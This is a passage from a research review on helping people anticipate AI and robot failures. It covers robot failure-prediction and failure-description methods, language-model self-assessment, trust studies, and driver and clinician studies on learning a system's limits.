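Students who saw the AI's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules, probably because they relied on it less, but they underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at. Students who saw its strengths first judged those strengths more accurately, but seem to have relied on the AI too much.

Neither order made people significantly better at estimating the AI's accuracy on the things it recognised badly. The students also predicted, for each of 12 video frames, whether the AI would match it to a search. They were right about 60% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing, and the order made no significant difference. Explanations of the AI's answers made them more confident in these predictions but no more accurate.

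Starting with the AI's weaknesses seems to have made students more careful without teaching them where it would fail. Developers who want to prevent serious errors might still introduce a system this way, but users would also need to learn what it does well.

### Repeated failures of the same kind

Users should be better able to anticipate the next failure after seeing the same kind three times than after seeing three different kinds. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) compared people's reactions to repeated and varied failures. Fifty-four people each worked with a robot on six tangram puzzles, which involve fitting flat pieces into an outline. The robot failed once in each of the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. Each time, it froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a piece in the wrong place, or didn't close its gripper far enough and carried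 on without a piece. Eighteen people saw the same failure three times, and 36 saw each failure once.

Average trust fell from 6.7 to 5.7 out of 7 after the first failure, then changed little. It did not differ significantly between people who saw the same kind of failure repeated and those who saw different kinds. After the second failure, people who had seen two different kinds rated the robot as less intelligent than those who had seen the same kind twice, but this difference had disappeared by the third. This is weak evidence that varied failures do more damage than repeated ones, especially since only six people saw each kind of failure repeated.

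Participants considered freezing the least serious failure and a misplaced piece about as serious as a failed grasp, which differs from what the betting experiment would suggest. The consequences of the failures may explain this. The frozen robot eventually placed its piece, whereas the one in the betting experiment gave up. A misplaced piece got in the way of the rest of the puzzle, and one person said it "made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong". How much a failure disrupts the task may matter more than whether it is a slip, a lapse or a mistake.

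The robot's response to a failure also affected trust. It either did nothing, apologised and said that something might have gone wrong, or apologised, named the problem and corrected it where necessary. Both kinds of apology raised trust after a failed grasp or a misplaced piece, with no significant difference between them. A vague apology can therefore restore trust about as well as a specific one, but it doesn't tell users what happened, so they are no better prepared for the next failure.

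An ideal reasoner would learn much more about the next failure from a repeated one. Suppose an owner starts out thinking that the three kinds are equally likely, with a belief as firm as if they had already seen one of each. If they then see a robot fail *n* times, *k* of them by freezing, the chance that its next failure will be a freeze is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 3)

After three freezes, this is 4/6, or 67%. After one failure of each kind, it is 2/6, or 33%, the same as before the owner had seen any. Both owners have seen three failures and may trust the robot equally, but only the one who saw three freezes has a good idea of what to prepare for. Tabatabaei and colleagues measured trust and perceived intelligence but didn't ask participants which failure they expected next, so their study doesn't show whether people learned this.

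## How well systems can estimate their own failures

Software can often detect that a robot's attempt is going wrong, but mostly once the attempt is well under way. It is less reliable at estimating, before the robot moves, whether the attempt will fail, and at predicting what form a failure will take. An owner deciding whether to send the robot to fetch a vase would need both predictions.

Norton, Admoni and colleagues, in *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, point out that a robot can assess itself before, during or after a task. Existing methods produce three main outputs:

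| Output | Example | When it is usually available |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | "70% likely to succeed" | Before the task, with updates during it |
| Alarm | "This attempt is failing" | During the task |
| Description of the failure | "The gripper let the vase slip" | Mostly after the failed step |

### A probability that changes as the robot works

Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026), in *VLA-Scope*, predict failures of OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their software works in four steps:

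1. Before the robot moves, it checks whether the first camera image and the instruction look unfamiliar. If they do, it picks the likeliest of seven causes, such as a moved camera or different lighting.
2. As the robot works, it tracks how far and how abruptly the arm moves and how often the gripper switches between opening and closing.
3. It averages the robot model's internal activity from the tenth action onwards.
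4. It combines all this into 53 numbers, *x*, and calculates a failure score between 0 and 1 after every action: *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*b* + *w*·*x*)). The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from earlier attempts with known outcomes.

The test used 1,400 simulated attempts under unfamiliar conditions, of which 649 failed. Each attempt could last up to 220 actions. The software always predicted outcomes for a task it hadn't trained on.

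| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Only the type of unfamiliar condition | 0.67 |
| Everything up to action 10 | 0.69 |
| Everything up to action 30 | 0.77 |
| Everything up to action 60 | 0.85 |

With an alarm threshold of 50%, the software's scores at action 60 caught 71% of the failures and wrongly flagged 13% of the successes. But scores fluctuate, and many successful attempts had briefly crossed the threshold earlier. If we count every attempt that had triggered an alarm by action 60, the software caught 84% of the failures and wrongly flagged 51% of the successes. An owner who responds to the first alarm would experience these higher rates.

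Some of the wrong predictions are easy to understand. In one attempt, the robot paused while grasping an object, which raised its failure score to 52%, but it then completed the task. In another, the score was 42% at action 60, when nothing looked wrong, but the robot soon almost stopped moving and ran out of time.

A simple timer would also have detected the failures well. All but 25 of the 751 successful attempts had finished by action 160, so an alarm at that point would have caught every failure and flagged only 3% of the successes. This is partly because attempts that ran out of time were counted as failures. The software's advantage is that it gives an earlier warning, since an alarm at action 160 would be no help with a vase that falls at action 70.

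Zhu and colleagues measured how well the score separates failures from successes, but not whether it matches how often the robot actually fails. The software learned from attempts that failed 46% of the time, so its score would probably overstate the risk for a robot that rarely fails.

### An alarm learned from successes

Robots fail in so many ways that it is hard to collect examples of them all. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, therefore trained an alarm using only successful attempts. Their best-performing version works like this:

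1. A neural network learns to turn what the robot observes during successful demonstrations into random noise with a known distribution.
2. During a new attempt, the network converts each observation *O* in the same way. A familiar observation gives a typical noise vector *Z*, while an unfamiliar one tends to give an unusually long vector. The score is the squared length, ‖*Z*‖².
3. The researchers run the robot until they have a separate set of successes, then calculate the average score μₜ at each moment *t* and a margin *h*ₜ above it. They choose the margin so that a new successful attempt should stay below μₜ + *h*ₜ from start to finish at least 95% of the time.
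4. The alarm goes off the first time the score exceeds this limit.

The third step uses conformal prediction, a way of setting limits from past data without assuming a particular distribution. It keeps false alarms to about 5% of successful attempts, as long as new attempts resemble the ones used to set the limit. It does not guarantee that the alarm will catch any particular share of failures.

Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raise no alarm. Guessing scores 50%. The best score was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. With a false alarm rate of 5%, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean catching 57% of failures. These averages somewhat overstate the performance a developer could expect, because they use whichever version of the alarm did best in each setting, which a developer wouldn't know beforehand.

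The main weakness of this approach is that unfamiliar conditions don't always lead to failure. In tests where real robots folded a towel or wiped up a spill, the researchers made some attempts harder by crumpling the towel and leaving a spatula beside it, or by swapping a white or grey towel for a green one. The robots still succeeded in roughly half to three quarters of these attempts. Most versions of the alarm did worse when their limits were set using ordinary conditions, and in some cases they flagged nearly every success. Setting new limits for each situation can help, but it first requires successful attempts in that situation, which an owner who has just bought a green towel doesn't have.

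*SAFE* (2025) describes an alternative that learns from both successes and failures. A small network predicts failure from the robot model's internal activity, which tends to look similar across tasks when the robot is failing. On simulated tasks that the network hadn't trained on, its average AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.71 for an adapted version of the score by Xu and colleagues. The probabilities that the robot models assigned to their own outputs scored much lower, at 0.54 to 0.62. A robot model's internal activity can therefore contain useful signs of failure that those probabilities don't reflect. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses disagreement between a robot's successive plans, each several movements long, as another possible sign of failure.

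### Whether the alarm comes in time

An alarm can be accurate and still come too late. In one of the simulations by Xu and colleagues, the alarm went off as a part slipped from the gripper. An alarm at that point could prompt the robot to stop and try again, but it wouldn't keep a dropped vase from breaking.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted only alarms raised no later than the failure. They used an AI model to mark when each failed attempt first visibly went wrong, then trained their software only on what came before that moment. They reasoned that later images mostly show what an attempt looks like once it has failed, rather than when it is about to fail.

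The researchers varied the alarm's sensitivity so that it flagged between 0% and 40% of successes. The table shows the average share of failures caught in time across that range. An alarm that went off at random would average at most 20%.

| Setting | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots | 67% to 75% | 39% to 48% |
| Real robot | 48% | 26% |

This was the best method on new tasks in four of the six settings, but on the real robot it was only slightly better than a random alarm. The real-robot test included only eight tasks in total.

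The same software sets an alarm threshold only if it finds one that meets two targets chosen by the developer: the highest acceptable rate of false alarms and the lowest acceptable share of failures caught in time. In 4 to 7 of the 14 simulated test runs, depending on the target, it found none. When it found one, both targets held on familiar tasks, but on new tasks the false-alarm target held in only 40% to 86% of the runs. Being able to leave the alarm unset is still useful, because an owner is better off with no alarm than with one that they wrongly believe is reliable.

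### What a false alarm costs

Even a fairly good detector gives mostly false alarms if the robot rarely fails. Suppose a detector catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successes, on a robot that fails 5% of the time. Over 1,000 tasks:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Successes | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All tasks | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are right, or about 30%. Podolinsky and colleagues give the general formula, which follows from Bayes' rule. If the robot fails at a share π of tasks, and the detector catches a share *T* of failures and flags a share *F* of successes, the share of alarms that are right is

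π*T* / [π*T* + (1 − π)*F*]

With the same detector, 89% of alarms would be right on a robot that fails half the time, and only 7% on one that fails 1% of the time. So as a robot improves, its owner will find the alarm less believable.

The published share of alarms that were right depends on how often the tested robot failed, and researchers usually test detectors on robots that fail often. In the 1,400 attempts studied by Zhu and colleagues, 83% of the alarms showing at action 60 were right. With the same error rates on a robot that fails 5% of the time, 23% would be right. If the owner of that robot responded to every alarm up to action 60, only 8% of those alarms would be right. Podolinsky and colleagues calculated that at least 58% to 71% of their alarms would be right, but that minimum also depends on how often the robot fails.

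An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth having. In the example, the failure rate is 30% after an alarm and 1.2% without one, so the alarm separates risky tasks from safe ones quite well. Whether the owner should respond depends on the cost of checking. Say each check takes a minute and always prevents the failure:

- Responding to every alarm takes 135 minutes and prevents 40 failures, or about 3.4 minutes per failure.
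- Watching the other 865 tasks as well would prevent 10 more failures, at 86.5 minutes each.

The owner should therefore ignore the alarm if preventing a failure is worth less than about 3 minutes of their time, as with a dropped sock. They should watch every task if it is worth more than about 87 minutes, as it might be with an heirloom vase. In between, they should check only when the alarm goes off. Without a detector, watching every task would take 20 minutes per failure prevented.

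### Describing what went wrong

Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024), in *AHA*, trained a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, to describe robot failures in words. They created the training examples by spoiling successful attempts:

1. They took successful simulated attempts at 79 tasks and split each into short steps, such as picking up a cube.
2. Software changed each attempt in one of seven ways. It left the gripper open, loosened the grip partway, moved the hand to the wrong place, turned it wrongly, left out a turn, changed the order of the steps or swapped the object.
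3. Since the software knew what it had changed, it could write the correct description from a template, such as "The robot gripper rotated with an incorrect roll angle". This produced about 49,000 examples.
4. The model trained on these examples together with ordinary questions about pictures.
5. To judge a new attempt, the model receives a grid of images showing the robot's progress from each camera. It answers whether the latest step succeeded and, if not, gives a reason.

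Another language model rated descriptions from AHA and GPT-4o from 0 to 1 by how closely each matched the correct one. GPT-4o, a general model, saw five examples first.

| Test | Right about success or failure: AHA | GPT-4o | Match of description: AHA | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New simulated tasks | 70% | 61% | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| A different simulator | 100% | 97% | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Real robots | 64% | 57% | 0.47 | 0.42 |

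AHA's descriptions were hardly better than GPT-4o's by this measure, and both did worst on real robots. AHA had a much larger lead on measures of shared wording, probably because it had learned the phrasing of the templates. The first two columns also give little information about false alarms. The model from which the researchers built AHA was right at most 8% of the time, far below chance, which suggests that nearly all the test cases were failures and that this model rarely recognised one.

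A larger comparison casts doubt on the value of this special training. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors based on vision-language models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. The best had an average balanced accuracy of 77%. Models specially trained to detect robot failures did worse than every general model except the smallest, and worse than the models they were built from. When the evidence was unclear, the detectors tended to classify the attempt as a success, and longer reasoning didn't correct this. People made a similar error when they watched the robot throw away the thermos, so a detector of this kind might miss the same smoothly executed mistakes as the robot's owner.

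AHA is also limited to the kinds of failure it has seen. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that its descriptions stay close to its training examples, and none of the seven changes covers, for example, a robot that grips a glass too hard and breaks it. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) criticises earlier models for assuming a fixed list of failures, which reduces describing a failure to choosing from the list.

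### Predicting the kind of failure

AHA mostly describes steps the robot has already taken, so the failures it reports are observed, not estimated. Duan and colleagues also tested it before the robot acted. A planning system simulated each plan, and AHA explained why plans had failed in the simulation and checked whether the final one achieved the goal. Over three tasks with ten trials each, the robot succeeded about 37 percentage points more often with AHA in this role than with GPT-4o. An owner could in principle read the same explanations before approving a task. But the experiment measured how often the robot succeeded, not how accurately the explanations predicted real failures, and a simulation can't reveal a problem it doesn't model.

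When its alarm goes off, Podolinsky and colleagues' software predicts the kind of failure, choosing from ten types such as a failed grasp or a failed placement. On new simulated tasks, it did up to 79% better than always naming the most common type. That baseline is low because the researchers gave each type equal weight, however rare. If all ten types occurred in the test, the baseline would score 10%, and a 79% improvement would bring the score to only about 18%. On new real-robot tasks, the improvement was only 8%.

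Giving rare failures as much weight as common ones makes sense if the rare ones are dangerous, but the resulting score doesn't show whether an owner would choose the right precaution more often. Suppose half of a robot's failures are drops, and the owner has time for only one precaution. If the predicted type is right 40% of the time, the owner would be right more often by always preparing for a drop. The software could still help by naming its three most likely types, since the owner could then prepare for the most harmful one.

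### Language models and tasks nobody has tried

A language model can estimate its chance of success before it starts a task, but tests show that its estimate tends to be too high. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, although most were better than chance at distinguishing their likely successes from their likely failures. Several models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. Newer and larger models in this study generally weren't better at distinguishing successes from failures, though models released since then may judge themselves better. The robot detectors had an advantage over the language models because they had learned from hundreds of attempts with known outcomes.

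Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, tried to predict how hard a task is for AI agents in general without running any of them on it. An agent here is a language model together with the software that lets it act. The researchers first collected the results of 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including programming, mathematics and web browsing. They then used item response theory, as Kelly and colleagues did for trivia, to estimate each agent's ability θ and each task's difficulty β:

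P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

An agent with an ability of 1 would have a 73% chance of success on a task of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. To predict the difficulty, β, of a new task, a language model first processes the task description and writes out its reasoning. Smaller models then calculate their uncertainty about each next word in that text. A statistical model predicts β from the level and pattern of this uncertainty, along with other features of the task.

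The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty (1 for a perfect ordering, 0 for a random one) was 0.40 for new tasks from familiar benchmarks and 0.23 for benchmarks new to the statistical model. In a related analysis, the method correctly picked the harder of two tasks 68% of the time on familiar benchmarks and 60% on new ones, compared with 50% for guessing. This accuracy may be enough for a developer deciding which tasks to test first, and the method used about a twenty-fifth of the computation of a typical set of trials. But it would give very little warning to someone with a single unusual request.

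Krsteski and Meyer also show that a useless estimate can still have a high AUC. When they gave every task the same difficulty, the AUC across all agents and tasks was still 0.72, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. Someone who owns one AI needs to know which tasks it will fail, rather than how it compares with other AIs. A developer who reports an AUC for failure predictions should therefore calculate it separately for each system.

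### Finding groups of failures in test data

Developers can also search past results for the kinds of cases a system handles badly. Slice discovery software looks for clusters of similar cases with many errors, much as Mozannar and colleagues' training software does. A person then examines each cluster and writes down what its cases have in common. This can become a behaviour description, such as "often misses bicycles at night".

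Some programs find groups of images on which a model does badly, but a person must still work out from each group what the model struggles with, and can get it wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), 15 people looked at 40 groups of images found by two such programs and tried to work out where an object-detection model did badly. The groups helped them somewhat more than a simple baseline did, but they still had difficulty forming correct hypotheses from the images. For example, a group of night-time street scenes with bicycles could mean that the model struggles with darkness, with bicycles or only with the two together.

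Some clusters also arise by chance. If a system fails on 10% of cases at random, a group of 20 cases has about a 4% chance of containing five or more failures. A program that examines 200 separate groups would find, on average, eight or nine that seem to fail at least 25% of the time, even though no real weakness exists. Before warning users about a group, a developer should collect new cases that fit the description and check that the system fails unusually often on those too.

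### How people respond to a predicted failure

*Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compared a robot that predicted problems with one that explained them afterwards. The 186 participants watched three videos of a robot that had to pick up a screw and put it in a tray. In each video, an experimenter caused a problem by emptying the screw bin, moving it or putting the tray out of reach.

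In one version, the robot said only that it could not complete its task. In another, it tried, failed and named the action that had failed. In the third, software constantly checked the conditions the task depended on, such as whether the tray was within reach. When one no longer held, the robot explained why it would not be able to do the next step. Participants then chose the cause of the problem from a list.

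| | No explanation | Explained afterwards | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right cause: empty bin | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Chose the right cause: moved bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Chose the right cause: tray out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| Average trust (out of 7) | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

When asked which explanation they preferred, 127 people chose the prediction and 49 chose the later explanation. The predictions came earlier, but they also gave the underlying cause, while the later explanations identified only the action that had failed. A robot that stopped and then said the tray was too far away might have helped people just as much. Participants also had to identify what had gone wrong in the video, not predict what would go wrong next time, so the study tests diagnosis more than anticipation.

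Every prediction in the study was correct, so the higher trust was at least partly deserved. The study doesn't show how people would react to a robot whose warnings were right 30% of the time. Studies with inaccurate estimates have used confidence ratings. For example, Conlon and colleagues found that people tended to follow a robot's reports even when the reports were random. None of these studies gave people an inaccurate description of how a system would fail, so they don't show whether people would notice the error or take the wrong precaution.

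One result from LeMasurier and colleagues suggests that a true explanation could still mislead users. When the bin was empty, the later explanation was that the robot could not pick up a screw because it was "not able to detect" one. Of the people who heard this, 52% concluded that the bin contained screws the robot couldn't see, compared with 5% of those who heard no explanation. Someone with that belief might adjust the lights or clean the camera when the robot just needed more screws.

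## Evidence from drivers, clinicians and published AI documentation

Most experiments on failure information last an hour or less, but researchers have followed drivers for weeks as they used the same driver assistance system. Drivers who know a system's limits in advance seem better prepared for them, though they tend to forget any they don't encounter.

### Warnings that drivers remember and forget

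Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it down behind other vehicles. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to step in. In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave each of 51 people one of three descriptions of such a system. One was accurate, one left out problems that would occur, and one added problems that never would. Everyone then used the same system to drive the same 56 km of simulated highway three times over six weeks.

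The drivers also did a visual task on a screen throughout each drive. The researchers used this task to measure awareness, because a driver who expects trouble should look at the road and do less of the task. The results are in the doctoral thesis *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*.

| Description | Trust over three drives | When drivers eased off the screen task |
|---|---|---|
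| Accurate | Rose steadily | When a problem was likely |
| Left out real problems | Fell steadily | Only after meeting the problem once |
| Added false problems | Started lower, then rose | Less awareness of the false problems by the second drive |

This is some of the best evidence that a written failure case can help people anticipate a failure. Drivers given the accurate description became more careful in situations where the system might fail, which a general loss of trust would not explain. However, each group had only 17 people, and the crashes were simulated, so drivers were in no physical danger.

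Trust rose among drivers given the accurate description, even though they experienced the same failures as drivers given the idealised one. A perfectly rational person who already allowed for those failures could react the same way.

Experience brought the three groups' mental models closer together, and drivers gradually dropped the false warnings, but drivers can also forget true ones. In a second study in the thesis, 15 people read the owner's manual for a real car with adaptive cruise control, then drove it ten times along the same route over two months. They tended to forget the limits they had read about but not experienced. Their trust levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 3.5 hours.

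Ten drives without a failure are weak evidence that the failure can't happen. Suppose a manual describes a failure that happens on 1% of drives, and a driver is 90% sure that the manual is right. If the manual is right, the chance of ten drives without the failure is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. By Bayes' rule, the driver should still be 89% sure after those ten drives. A driver who no longer expects the failure has therefore forgotten the warning, because the drives gave them little reason to doubt it.

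The thesis recommends reminding drivers of a system's limits from time to time, for example on the dashboard display. A reminder would probably work best when the limit becomes relevant, such as when heavy rain begins.

### The same facts with a different emphasis

Two accurate descriptions of a system can leave people with different beliefs about it. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) tested this with 90 drivers on a public highway in Maryland. The car had Cadillac's Super Cruise, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road at all times.

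The researchers hid the brand and called the system "AutonoDrive" for half the drivers and "DriveAssist" for the other half. The AutonoDrive material emphasised what the system could do and showed a smiling driver with their hands behind their head. The DriveAssist material emphasised its limits and showed the driver's hands near the wheel. Both sets of material contained the same safety information. Drivers received the material as a booklet, a video or a demonstration, then answered questions. They then drove about 31 miles with a researcher beside them and answered many of the same questions again.

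All but two of the 90 understood that they had to keep paying attention to the road. They differed more in what they thought the system could do.

| | DriveAssist (limits) | AutonoDrive (capabilities) |
|---|---|---|
| Knew after driving that it doesn't respond to cars at the sides | 84% | 44% |
| Knew after driving that it doesn't respond to cars behind | 89% | 69% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
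| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Said the name made the system sound too capable | 11% | 42% |

Before the drive, the AutonoDrive group was also more confident that the system would avoid a collision in all eight situations the researchers described, such as a deer walking towards the lane. The system probably wouldn't have done enough to prevent a collision in most of them.

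Much of this looks like a shift in criterion, because the AutonoDrive group was more confident in the system whether or not that confidence was justified. The answers about cars at the sides and behind could mean that the DriveAssist group was better at telling the system's strengths from its weaknesses, since everyone knew that it responded to cars ahead. But the question about cars ahead may have been so easy that even a much more cautious group would have answered it correctly.

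Driving the car did little to correct these beliefs. In the DriveAssist group, the share who wrongly expected the system to slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%. The two groups' answers about collisions became more alike, with significant differences in only three of the eight situations, but mainly because the DriveAssist drivers had become more confident. The AutonoDrive drivers' answers about collisions didn't change significantly.

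Drivers in Beggiato and Krems's simulator study became more accurate with experience, probably because they met the system's limits. Few drivers on a quiet highway in dry daylight had that chance. The highway drivers seem to have generalised from half an hour of smooth driving to curves and other situations they hadn't seen the system handle.

A smooth demonstration may have a similar effect. Drivers who had watched a researcher use the system kept their feet away from the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 58% for those who had read the booklet and 49% for those who had seen the video. The demonstration group was also the least likely to take back the wheel within four seconds when the system unexpectedly handed over control. These response times are rough, because the researcher often told slow drivers to take the wheel. It is also unclear whether the name, wording, pictures or tone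 of voice mattered most, because the two versions differed in all of them.

### Meeting a system's limits at first hand

*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared drivers who had experienced a system's limits with drivers who hadn't. Each driver made five 25-minute trips through a simulated city. For 22 of them, the car handled everything until late in the final trip. For the other 23, the car reached a limit five times on every trip, such as a difficult left turn or heavy rain, and four seconds before each one, it asked the driver to take over. Then, late in the final trip, everyone's car approached a construction barrier without slowing down or giving a warning.

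| | Had met no limits | Had met limits |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Reacted only after passing the speed limit sign before the barrier | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had met limits reacted significantly faster. They had probably become more watchful in general rather than learned to expect this particular failure, because the earlier limits had nothing to do with construction barriers and had always come with a warning. They looked at the instrument display more, although both groups spent about a fifth of the time with their eyes off the road.

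Some of the difference may have existed from the start. The researchers ran the two versions as separate studies several months apart, and the drivers who would later encounter the system's limits trusted it less even before their first trip. A study that randomly assigned drivers to the two versions would be more convincing.

Any extra vigilance after a failure may also be short-lived. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, studied drivers in a simulated car that lets them do other things until it asks them to take over. The drivers' trust fell after the automation failed but later recovered fully. They watched the road and the system more closely when the failure began, then relaxed as soon as it ended.

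Drivers who are told about a system's limits can be less ready to take over than drivers who are told how it works. In the simulator study *Trust rises, attention falls* (2026), 55 people each heard one of three short briefings before a 15-minute automated drive. One gave only basic instructions, another explained how the car's cameras sensed its surroundings, and the third emphasised conditions that limit the system, such as rain and fog. Trust rose by similar amounts in all three groups. Then a car ahead braked too hard for the system to handle, and the system prompted the driver to take over.

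The median reaction time was 2.1 seconds after the briefing on the cameras, 2.8 seconds after the one on limits and 2.7 seconds after the basic one. Only the difference between the camera and limits briefings was significant. The weather stayed clear, so drivers who had heard about rain and fog may have been watching for the wrong warning signs. The groups had only about 14 to 21 people each, and the drive included one emergency.

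Both studies compared information about capabilities with information about limits, but this result doesn't contradict Singer and Jenness because the materials differed. The AutonoDrive material promoted the system, while the camera briefing explained how its system worked and why poor images could make it fail.

Studies disagree about whether knowing more about a system leads to better reactions. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) found that drivers' mental models influenced how they reacted when the system failed, but their trust in it did not. AAA's *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022) reports that mental model scores did not predict how drivers responded to unusual situations in a simulator, probably because the sample was small. *Training to Support Appropriate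 Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023) describes mixed results on whether knowing a system's limits affects how much drivers trust and rely on it.

### What happens in ordinary driving

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators or from drives with a researcher in the car. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* includes observations of everyday driving over six to eight weeks. Drivers used partial automation more than 70% of the time, and this share stayed fairly steady, though they used it less when driving was more demanding. In a separate test, drivers who had spent six weeks getting used to such a system paid less attention to driving, at least on simpler roads.

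Drivers who switch the system off in demanding conditions may know where it is weak, or they may just prefer to be in control when driving feels difficult. To tell these apart, researchers would need to ask drivers what they expected the system to do, or look for situations that are hard for the system but feel easy to a person.

Months of experience don't necessarily correct a driver's poor mental model. In AAA's six-month study from 2022, drivers who knew a lot about their systems at the start understood them better by the end. Those who knew little didn't improve, whether or not they had been confident, and some understood less than before. Salehi (2025) interviewed people about Tesla's Autopilot and found that most had a reasonable early understanding of it, but some misunderstood its limits in city driving.

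More structured practice might help. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS*, drivers came to understand adaptive cruise control better over four simulator sessions in which they encountered situations it handles badly. Their understanding improved whether they encountered only routine examples or rare ones as well.

### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians often want to know about an AI's general tendencies before they use it. In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions about prostate cancer. As well as the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the AI's known strengths and limitations, what its designers had optimised it to do, and its point of view, such as how strictly it judged borderline cases. They compared this to what they know about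 the colleagues they ask for second opinions.

Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024), in *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, interviewed 12 health professionals and four students about how to introduce a clinical AI. Besides the usual performance figures, the participants wanted benchmarks for comparison, information about practical benefits and a chance to try the system themselves.

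These interviews show what clinicians want, which may not be what helps them anticipate errors. Home users, for example, valued a related task's success rate even when it misled them. But clinicians have a good reason to ask how strict an AI is. As an invented example, suppose two AIs each examine 1,000 biopsies, 200 of them cancerous, and each makes 100 errors.

| | Cautious AI | Strict AI |
|---|---|---|
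| Cancers missed | 10 of 200 | 90 of 200 |
| Healthy samples flagged | 90 of 800 | 10 of 800 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that "cancer" is right | 68% | 92% |
| Chance that "no cancer" is right | 99% | 90% |

A pathologist who knows only that two AIs are each 90% accurate can't tell which answers to check. One who also knows that the first tends to report cancer that isn't there and the second tends to miss it would double-check the first AI's positive results and the second's negative ones. Users may not notice such tendencies themselves, as Inkpen and colleagues found with the blood vessel game.

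### What published documents tell users

Many AI developers release a new model with a system card that describes how they tested the model and what they found. How well the card helps users anticipate errors depends largely on how it describes those errors. The following statements about a language model are invented.

| Form | Example | What a user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 4% of its factual claims are wrong | Decide how much checking is worthwhile overall |
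| Case | It once cited a court ruling that doesn't exist | Watch for invented rulings, without knowing how common they are |
| Behaviour description | One in five court rulings it cites doesn't exist | Check every ruling and spend less time on other claims |

A benchmark score is a frequency for the benchmark's own questions, so for someone with a different question it is only a related-task record.

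Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in some medical devices, to provide instructions for use. These must include the system's expected accuracy, how the developer measured it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. They must also describe circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. Where appropriate, they must include how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

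Instructions that followed this closely could resemble behaviour descriptions. For example, a clinic that reads "accuracy falls from 95% to 70% on blurred scans" learns which scans to check and why. Article 13 also requires the instructions to be clear and comprehensible, but it doesn't require developers to show that readers become better at anticipating errors. As the highway experiment showed, two documents with the same safety information can leave readers with very different expectations.

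The instructions are for "deployers", meaning organisations and people who use the system professionally. A hospital would receive them, but someone who uses an AI privately at home isn't a deployer under the Act. These rules were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

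Documentation helps only people who read it, and direct evidence on how many people read system cards or instructions for AI is hard to find. Research on cars gives some reason to doubt that many do. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025), most drivers receive little or no training on partial driving automation. In *Consumer Driving Automation System Education*, people found videos easier to understand than the owner's manual, and several said they would watch a video first and turn to the manual for details. People who had seen videos also felt more familiar with the technology, though this doesn't show that they could predict its failures.

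In the on-road study of adaptive cruise control, all the participants read the manual because the researchers asked them to, but they still forgot parts of it. Developers might therefore do better to put the most important warnings in the product itself and keep the full document for people who need the details. Professional buyers could also use the document to decide what to teach their staff.

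### When an update moves the errors

Failure information can go out of date as soon as a developer changes the system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* gives the example of a doctor whose AI is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it with elderly patients. The developer then installs a new version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. Because the doctor still trusts the AI with these patients, she may accept its wrong predictions without checking them.

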